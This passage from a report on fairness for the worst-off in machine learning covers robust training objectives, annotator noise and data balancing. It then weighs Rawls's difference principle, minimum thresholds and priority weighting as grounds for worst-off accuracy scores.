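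The danger is greatest when the worst group is very small. Zhang and colleagues warn that AFL generalises badly if the worst client has few examples, and AFL didn't always have the best worst-case accuracy in their experiments. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a lung-scan dataset with only five training scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma. If Group DRO moved 95% of the weight to that group, the classifier would learn almost entirely from five scans. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the group weights towards equality, which keeps one hard group from taking nearly all the weight.

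### Weight on careless labels

A high loss can also mean that the labels are wrong. Suppose nine annotators each have a loss of 0.3 and a tenth annotator clicked at random between two labels. No classifier can predict random clicks, so the tenth annotator's expected loss can't fall below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). At that loss, q-FFL gives the tenth annotator 20% of the weight when q = 1 and 88% when q = 5.

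Minimax training does even worse. If all ten annotators labelled the same comments, a classifier can keep the highest expected loss down to 0.69 only by predicting 50/50 for every comment, so one careless annotator makes the optimal classifier useless to the other nine.

This is a realistic risk for annotation data such as DICES, where careless raters may make up much of the worst tenth. The evidence for JTT is more reassuring. When Liu and colleagues replaced every example on JTT's Waterbirds error list with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. If mislabelled images had been doing much harm, accuracy should have risen. But each Waterbirds image has an objectively correct answer, so this result provides little evidence about annotators who disagree.

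A developer can limit the damage by removing raters who fail quality checks, choosing a small q, or using CVaR with a tail much larger than the likely share of careless raters. The last two methods also weaken protection for people with unusual views, because the developer can't tell them apart from people who click at random by loss alone.

### When the training objective makes no difference

For single items scored as right or wrong, training for CVaR is no better than minimising the average error, as explained earlier. The same can be true of smooth losses such as cross-entropy when groups submit different inputs but the probability of each label for a given input is the same in every group. Predicting those probabilities then minimises expected cross-entropy, however the groups are weighted. A classifier flexible enough to make the best prediction for every input is therefore optimal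 under average training, q-FFL and Group DRO. Reweighting can help only if the classifier is too simple to make those predictions or has too little data to learn them.

When people disagree about the same input, the weights do affect the prediction, but perhaps not in the way a developer hopes. In the earlier example, camps of 70 and 30 annotators always give opposite labels. With cross-entropy, average training leads to a prediction of 70/30, q-FFL with q = 1 to about 59/41, and minimax training to 50/50. For any finite q, the majority's answer stays above 50%, so training flattens the soft label without changing the hard label, and the 30 dissenters still have an accuracy of zero.

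Correcting conflicts between updates doesn't solve this problem. Irshaid and colleagues acknowledge that two updates pointing in exactly opposite directions can't both satisfy FedPCD's conditions. The image benchmarks in their study have agreed labels, so the large gains there are for clients who have different pictures rather than different opinions. Opposed opinions require the per-annotator models described earlier.

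### Balancing the data

The simplest alternative is to balance the training data once, before training. A developer can discard examples from large groups or repeat examples from small ones, or do the same with common and rare labels. Liu and colleagues mention that balancing the labels alone matched Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, where Group DRO scored 69.9% and ordinary training 57.4%. Balancing the labels doesn't require group labels in the training data.

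Balancing works less well when the units are people or devices. On Amazon-WILDS, the product-review benchmark, neither weighting each star rating equally nor using Group DRO improved the tenth-percentile score. Li and colleagues found that giving every device equal weight often made accuracies more even than q-FFL did on the training data, but less even on the test data. This is probably because fixed weights keep pushing the classifier to fit devices with very few examples, while q-FFL reduces a device's weight once its loss is low.

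Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, gave small clients more weight than large ones. They simulated ten clients that classified news articles, the smallest with 118 training examples and the largest with 34,742. The worst client's accuracy was 20.5% with FedAvg, 19.6% when the smallest client had about 1.8 times the weight of the largest, and 17.4% when it had about 17 times the weight. Differences this small from a single random seed can't show that reweighting hurts, but there is no sign that it helped. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, described earlier, Ditto closed only 4% to 12% of the worst client's gap, so personalisation may not help such clients much either, and a client with 118 examples may need more data.

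Balancing the data takes little work, so any paper proposing a new method for the worst-off should include it as a baseline, with settings chosen by the same validation score. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the new objective did more than correct for unbalanced data.

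## Judging whether the lowest scorers are the people fairness should protect

So far, this report has identified the lowest scorers only by sorting people by score. Giving them special weight requires a moral reason, and researchers often borrow one from John Rawls.

### What the difference principle says

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) proposes the difference principle, which allows some people better prospects only as part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. Suppose business owners can expect a better life than unskilled workers. This inequality is just if reducing it would leave the workers even worse off, for instance because owners would innovate less, but unjust if the workers would gain from reducing it. Equal basic liberties take priority over the principle, as do equal prospects for people with the same talent and motivation, whatever class they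 were born into.

The principle is about primary goods, which Rawls defines as things a rational person wants whatever else they want, including rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls compares how much of these goods people can expect to have, and deliberately doesn't measure how satisfied they are.

Rawls applies the principle to the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements, because these shape people's lives from birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, an institution belongs to the basic structure only if social cooperation generally depends on it. This test includes property law but excludes religion, however deeply it influences people.

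The least advantaged are a group, not the single unluckiest person. Rawls describes them as people whose family background, natural talents and luck were all less favourable than other people's. For practical use, he suggests counting either everyone whose income and wealth are roughly at or below an unskilled worker's, or everyone below half the median. He admits that any cut-off is somewhat ad hoc.

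Unlike the lowest tenth, the group below half the median can be empty. The ten users from the first section have a median accuracy of 92.5%, so only the tenth user, at 40%, falls below half the median. If all ten had 84.5% accuracy, the group would be empty.

Many papers call the difference principle "maximin", a name Rawls avoids because it usually refers to a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the two "very different things". The distinction matters because a well-known objection is to the rule for uncertainty. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane, which might crash. Under maximin, only the worst possible outcome counts, so the New Yorker should take the dull job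 however small the risk. A worst-off score doesn't have this problem, because it describes people whom the classifier already serves badly, not a remote possibility.

### Applying the principle to a classifier

Van der Meer and colleagues drew on Rawls for their worst-decile scores. They read him as requiring us to maximise the well-being of society's worst-off members, whom they equate with "the minority annotators, in this case".

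There is a good case for applying Rawls's idea to classifiers. A classifier often imposes one arrangement on many people who had no say in it, and Rawls denies that a larger total benefit can justify hardship for some of them. Some classifiers also directly affect primary goods. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a Dutch fraud-detection system that led to wrongful accusations against low-income families who received childcare benefits. Austria's public employment service scored job seekers with an algorithm that gave women, older people and disabled people lower scores, which reduced their access to support. Such systems are part of how a state distributes income and opportunity, so they arguably belong to the basic structure.

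Most classifiers are not part of the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, for which Rawls wrote his principles. He warns that the principles may not suit private associations or everyday conventions, and a spam filter is even less like a constitution than those are. He does expect that a suitably modified theory could help with other questions of justice, so his principles might still apply to classifiers, but anyone who applies them has to argue that they fit.

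A more serious problem is that accuracy isn't a primary good. A user with 40% accuracy may be richer than one with 95%. In a review of Rawls's book, the economist Kenneth Arrow asks how we can know other people's welfare well enough to apply a principle of justice, and accuracy is a weak substitute for that knowledge. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) proposes that evaluators assign a value to each combination of decision and true outcome. Suppose a moderation system makes 10 errors on 100 posts for each of two users. It wrongly removes ten of the first user's posts, a harm of 10 points each, and fails to remove ten insults aimed at the second, a harm of 1 point each. Both users have 90% accuracy, but the first has lost 100 points and the second 10.

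The fit is even worse when the units are annotators. An annotator's score measures how often the classifier gives the answer that person would give, which is closer to satisfaction than to a share of goods. Rawls also doesn't let people veto an arrangement because it goes against their more particular interests. If free trade benefits the least advantaged, for example, it is justified even though workers in a protected industry lose by it. Holding an unusual view about which comments are hateful doesn't by itself put anyone among the least advantaged. Moderation can silence people, and freedom of expression is a primary good, but that is a reason to measure how moderation affects the people who post, who may not be the annotators.

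Rawls's later defence of the principle raises another difficulty. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) explains that this defence rests on reciprocity. It starts from an equal division of income and wealth, and people who end up with more than an equal share must do so on terms that also benefit those with less. Annotators in the majority don't owe their high scores to any cooperation with the dissenters. Federated learning fits better, because the clients cooperate by contributing updates to a shared model. A natural starting point there would be the model each client could have trained alone.

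Even where the transfer makes sense, a score alone can't show that a classifier satisfies the principle. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that maximin, unlike equality, requires a comparison with the feasible alternatives. A worst-decile accuracy of 45% satisfies maximin if no available classifier does better, but not if another would reach 60%.

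The appeal to Rawls is therefore most convincing when a public system affects benefits, jobs or liberty and is scored on the people it affects. It is least convincing when the score measures agreement with paid annotators. The difference principle isn't really a reason to report annotators' scores, though there may be other good reasons, such as making sure that developers notice minority views.

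### Four kinds of low scorer

People end up in the lowest tenth for different reasons, and only some of those reasons give them a claim to a better classifier.

| Low scorer | Consistent when asked again? | Would more test labels raise the score? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a disadvantaged group | usually | no | collect better training data for the group |
| Person with a minority opinion | usually | no | predict people's answers separately, or decide openly whose view prevails |
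| Careless or hostile annotator | careless: often not; hostile: often yes | no | remove the labels |
| Person with an unlucky sample | usually | yes, on average | collect more test labels |

The categories can overlap. A member of a disadvantaged group may hold a minority opinion because of experiences that other annotators haven't had.

Baumann and colleagues use the term "claim differentiator" for a feature that gives some people a stronger claim to a benefit than others. Good faith is a plausible claim differentiator for annotators. Someone who clicked at random has no complaint if the classifier fails to predict the clicks, but a dissenter who read every comment carefully may have one.

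Van der Meer and colleagues caution that collecting minority and majority labels equally can be "overly sensitive to small minorities or noise", and recommend combining their approach with methods that deal with noisy labels. This caution applies at least as much to a score that may depend on two people. They also acknowledge that their scores capture labelling behaviour, not the full diversity of people's judgments. For example, two people may both label a comment hateful, one because of a slur and the other because they missed the sarcasm.

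#### Repeat labelling

Asking people to label some items twice compares their answers with their own earlier ones rather than with the majority's, so it doesn't penalise an unusual view. Suppose a careful annotator gives the same answer 75% of the time, in line with the 25% inconsistency rate mentioned earlier, and someone who clicks at random between two labels gives the same answer 50% of the time. If an evaluator repeats 20 items and requires at least 13 matching answers, about 10% of careful annotators fail and 13% of random clickers pass. With 50 repeats and a minimum of 32 matches, both error rates fall to about 3%. Repeating 50 items for each of the 17 people in the DICES tail would take 850 labels, about 1% of the labels in that dataset.

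The method misses some careless people. Someone who ignores the text and clicks "not hateful" nine times out of ten matches their earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), more often than the careful annotator does. The evaluator should therefore compare each person's consistency with what their own mix of labels would produce by chance. A hostile annotator who reverses every answer is also perfectly consistent, so the evaluator can't tell that person from a sincere dissenter by repetition alone.

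#### Explanations

Explanations can help with those cases. The HateXplain workers' highlights suggest that many of those who disagreed had read the post but applied a different threshold. A person who always reverses the obvious answer will find it harder to justify each label. But explanations take time to write and judge, and a language model can now produce a plausible one for any label. Evaluators may also accept the explanations they agree with and dismiss the others as careless.

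#### Demographic data

Demographic data can show whether low scorers come disproportionately from one group. If a group makes up a fifth of the 172 DICES raters, chance alone would put three or four of its members in the lowest 17 on average, and seven or more about 3% of the time. So seven would be some evidence of a pattern, but five would not. An evaluator who checks many groups needs stronger evidence, because one of them is likely to stand out by chance.

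Inferring an individual's opinion from demographics is much harder. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, call a comment hateful. Guessing each person's answer from their group would be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring individuals' views from group patterns, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. They also cite research in which people's moral values influenced their judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. Adding an annotator from a group therefore does not guarantee that the data will include the group's most common view, let alone all of its views.

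### Badly served people in well-served groups

Hertweck and colleagues object to worst-group averages because these averages can overlook the worst-off individuals. Theories of justice mostly concern individuals, and replacing "person" with "group" in the maximin rule changes whom it protects. To allow for outliers, Hertweck and colleagues propose measuring the average outcome for the worst-off 5% of people.

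Take 100 users in two groups of 50. In group A, 45 users have an accuracy of 95% and five have 20%, so the group's average is 87.5%. Everyone in group B has 80%. A developer can make one of two improvements:

| | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-decile mean | Lowest individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Raise everyone in group B to 84% | 84% | 52% | 20% |
| Raise the five users in group A to 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

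Worst-group accuracy favours the improvement for group B and does not rise when the accuracy of the five worst-served users triples. The worst-decile mean favours helping those five. Both improvements add 200 percentage points in total, so the choice between the measures depends only on who should get those points.

There are good reasons to report a group score as well. Rawls also reasons about groups, through representative people such as the unskilled worker, partly because a theory that had to weigh every particular position would be unmanageable. Group averages are also less noisy, and a developer can fix a shared problem such as an unfamiliar dialect. But these reasons don't justify ignoring the five users. Rawls later made it explicit that the least advantaged are whoever has the worst prospects under a given arrangement, not a group picked out by race or gender. This gives some support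 to sorting individuals by outcome.

### What an anonymous tenth hides

The opposite worry is that a worst-off score doesn't show who is at the bottom. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate this with six people from two groups who earn between €10 and €60 an hour. In the first distribution, one group earns €10, €30 and €50 and the other earns €20, €40 and €60. In the second, the marginalised group earns €10, €20 and €30 and the other earns €40, €50 and €60. Both distributions have the same minimum and the same sorted wages, so even leximin can't distinguish them. Anyone who cares about discrimination will prefer the first.

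An anonymous score also gives a group no basis for a complaint. If the lowest tenth consists mostly of non-native speakers, they can't learn this from a worst-decile mean of 50%, and the developer may not know either. A group that makes up at least a tenth of the users gets a guarantee about its average, as explained earlier, but its members can't tell from that guarantee whether they are worse off than everyone else.

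Hertweck and colleagues recommend two checks alongside the worst-off score. The first is whether members of each group are about equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%. The second compares the average outcome of the worst-off 5% within each group. In the example with 100 users, all five of the worst-served people belong to group A. Accuracy is 20% for the worst-off 5% of group A and 80% for the worst-off 5% of group B. Both checks therefore reveal a problem for some members of group A, even though that group has the higher average.

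The checks can conflict with the score. A classifier's worst-off users may come evenly from every group but be served worse than they would be by another classifier. Rawls puts fair equality of opportunity before the difference principle, which suggests that a developer could first rule out classifiers that show signs of bias between groups, then choose the one that is best for the worst-off. But no real classifier passes an exact equality test, so the developer has to decide how much imbalance to accept. A strict enough limit could rule out a classifier that is better for the worst-off members of every group.

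### Levelling down

The next example compares four moral positions. It gives the accuracy of three classifiers for two groups of equal size.

| Classifier | Worse-served group | Better-served group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% |
| B | 62% | 75% |
| C | 55% | 55% |

Equality favours C, although both groups do worse with C than with either alternative, a problem known as levelling down. Maximin favours B, because the worse-served group gets 62% accuracy. A minimum threshold of 60% allows both A and B, and average accuracy then favours A. Priority weighting, which gives the worse-served group's accuracy a larger but finite weight, favours A or B depending on that weight.

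Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons for rejecting levelling down, and they affect maximin to different degrees:

- It needlessly harms people for whom performance matters, such as patients. Maximin never prefers such harm, but a worst-decile mean is indifferent to harm above the lowest tenth. Leximin, or average accuracy as a tie-breaker, solves this.
- It shows a lack of equal concern, weakens solidarity and contributes to stigma. This applies less to maximin, which asks people to give something up only when someone worse off gains. Resentment is still possible if the sacrifice is large and the gain is tiny.
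- It wastes an opportunity to reduce long-standing social inequalities. An anonymous worst-off score is open to the same criticism, because raising it may not help any historically disadvantaged group.
- It conflicts with the aims of many theories of justice. Maximin is itself an alternative to strict equality, so this point doesn't count against it. But Mittelstadt and colleagues also criticise the field for measuring how performance is distributed while neglecting welfare, and a worst-off accuracy score does exactly that.

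Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" for losses to the better-served group that aren't needed to help anyone else. The better-served group loses 20 points in the move from A to B, but this is a trade-off rather than levelling down if the worse-served group could not gain its 2 points any other way.

Hertweck and colleagues mention two egalitarian philosophers, G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who reply that equality is the best account of justice even when it requires levelling down, though they accept that other values may outweigh it. Their position is more plausible when people compete. If a biased grading system gives one group the Bs it deserves and the other group Cs for equally good work, lowering the Bs to Cs would at least make the competition for university places fair. This argument doesn't apply to cancer detection, because nobody benefits when another patient's tumour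 is missed.

Collecting better data may also make it possible to reach equality without making anyone worse off. Baumann and colleagues respond that better data can still reflect inequalities in society, so it may not be enough.

The objection also applies to the group checks for the lowest tenth, because they require equality. Suppose 40 of the 50 worst-served users belong to one group and 10 to another group of the same size. A developer could even out the numbers by making the classifier fail 15 more people in the second group. Fifteen people from the first group would then leave the bottom 50, though the classifier would be no more accurate for them. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest requiring a minimum outcome for the worst-off 5% of each group instead of equal outcomes.

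### Minimum thresholds

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Hertweck and colleagues explain its appeal with an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only 40 units. If the food is divided equally, everyone gets four units and dies. Maximin also divides it equally if it counts units of food, because a minimum of four is better than a minimum of zero. Getting as many people as possible to five units would save eight of them. Similarly, a medical test that is useful only above 95% accuracy helps nobody if it is 90% accurate for everyone.

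A threshold should be applied to each person's score before scores are averaged over groups. Suppose users need an accuracy of 80%. In one group, 95% of users get 81% accuracy and the rest get 40%, so the average is about 79%. In another, 95% get 79% and the rest get 100%, so the average is just above 80%. If we test group averages, the second group passes even though nearly everyone in it falls short, while the first fails even though nearly everyone has enough. Hertweck and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold.

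Critics can object that the threshold is arbitrary but can decide the result, as it did in the earlier comparison of replacement scores. In the example with three classifiers, raising it from 60% to 61% changes the choice from A to B. Defenders can reply that some needs have a cut-off, such as the need for food or for a usable medical test. Where a need has no cut-off, a threshold is mainly a convenient target, and developers may stop improving the classifier once they reach it.

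### Priority weighting

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, without letting them outweigh everything else. For two groups, Baumann and colleagues write this as maximising

k × (worse-off group's average benefit) + (better-off group's average benefit), with k > 1.

Maximin is the extreme case in which k is infinite. With accuracy as the benefit and k = 3, classifier A scores 3 × 60 + 95 = 275 and classifier B scores 3 × 62 + 75 = 261, so A wins. B wins only if k is above 10, which means valuing one point for the worse-served group at more than ten points for the other. q-FFL makes a similar compromise between clients in federated learning.

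Rawls concedes that a view of this kind is "perhaps more plausible at first sight" than his own. One advantage of his principle is that we don't have to measure how much better off one person is than another. We only need to identify the worst-off position and know which arrangement is better for it. Priority weighting needs a common scale and a value for k, and no data can settle what k should be. Accuracy provides a scale, but ten points of accuracy may matter far more to one person than to another.

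Rawls also expects that whenever the better-off could gain a lot, there will be some way to help the worse-off too. A government can do this by taxing the gains, but a developer can't transfer accuracy from one user to another. Choices like the one between A and B, with a large loss on one side and a small gain on the other, are therefore much more likely with classifiers. This often makes priority weighting easier to defend for classifiers than strict maximin, provided the evaluator states k and shows how the choice changes with it.
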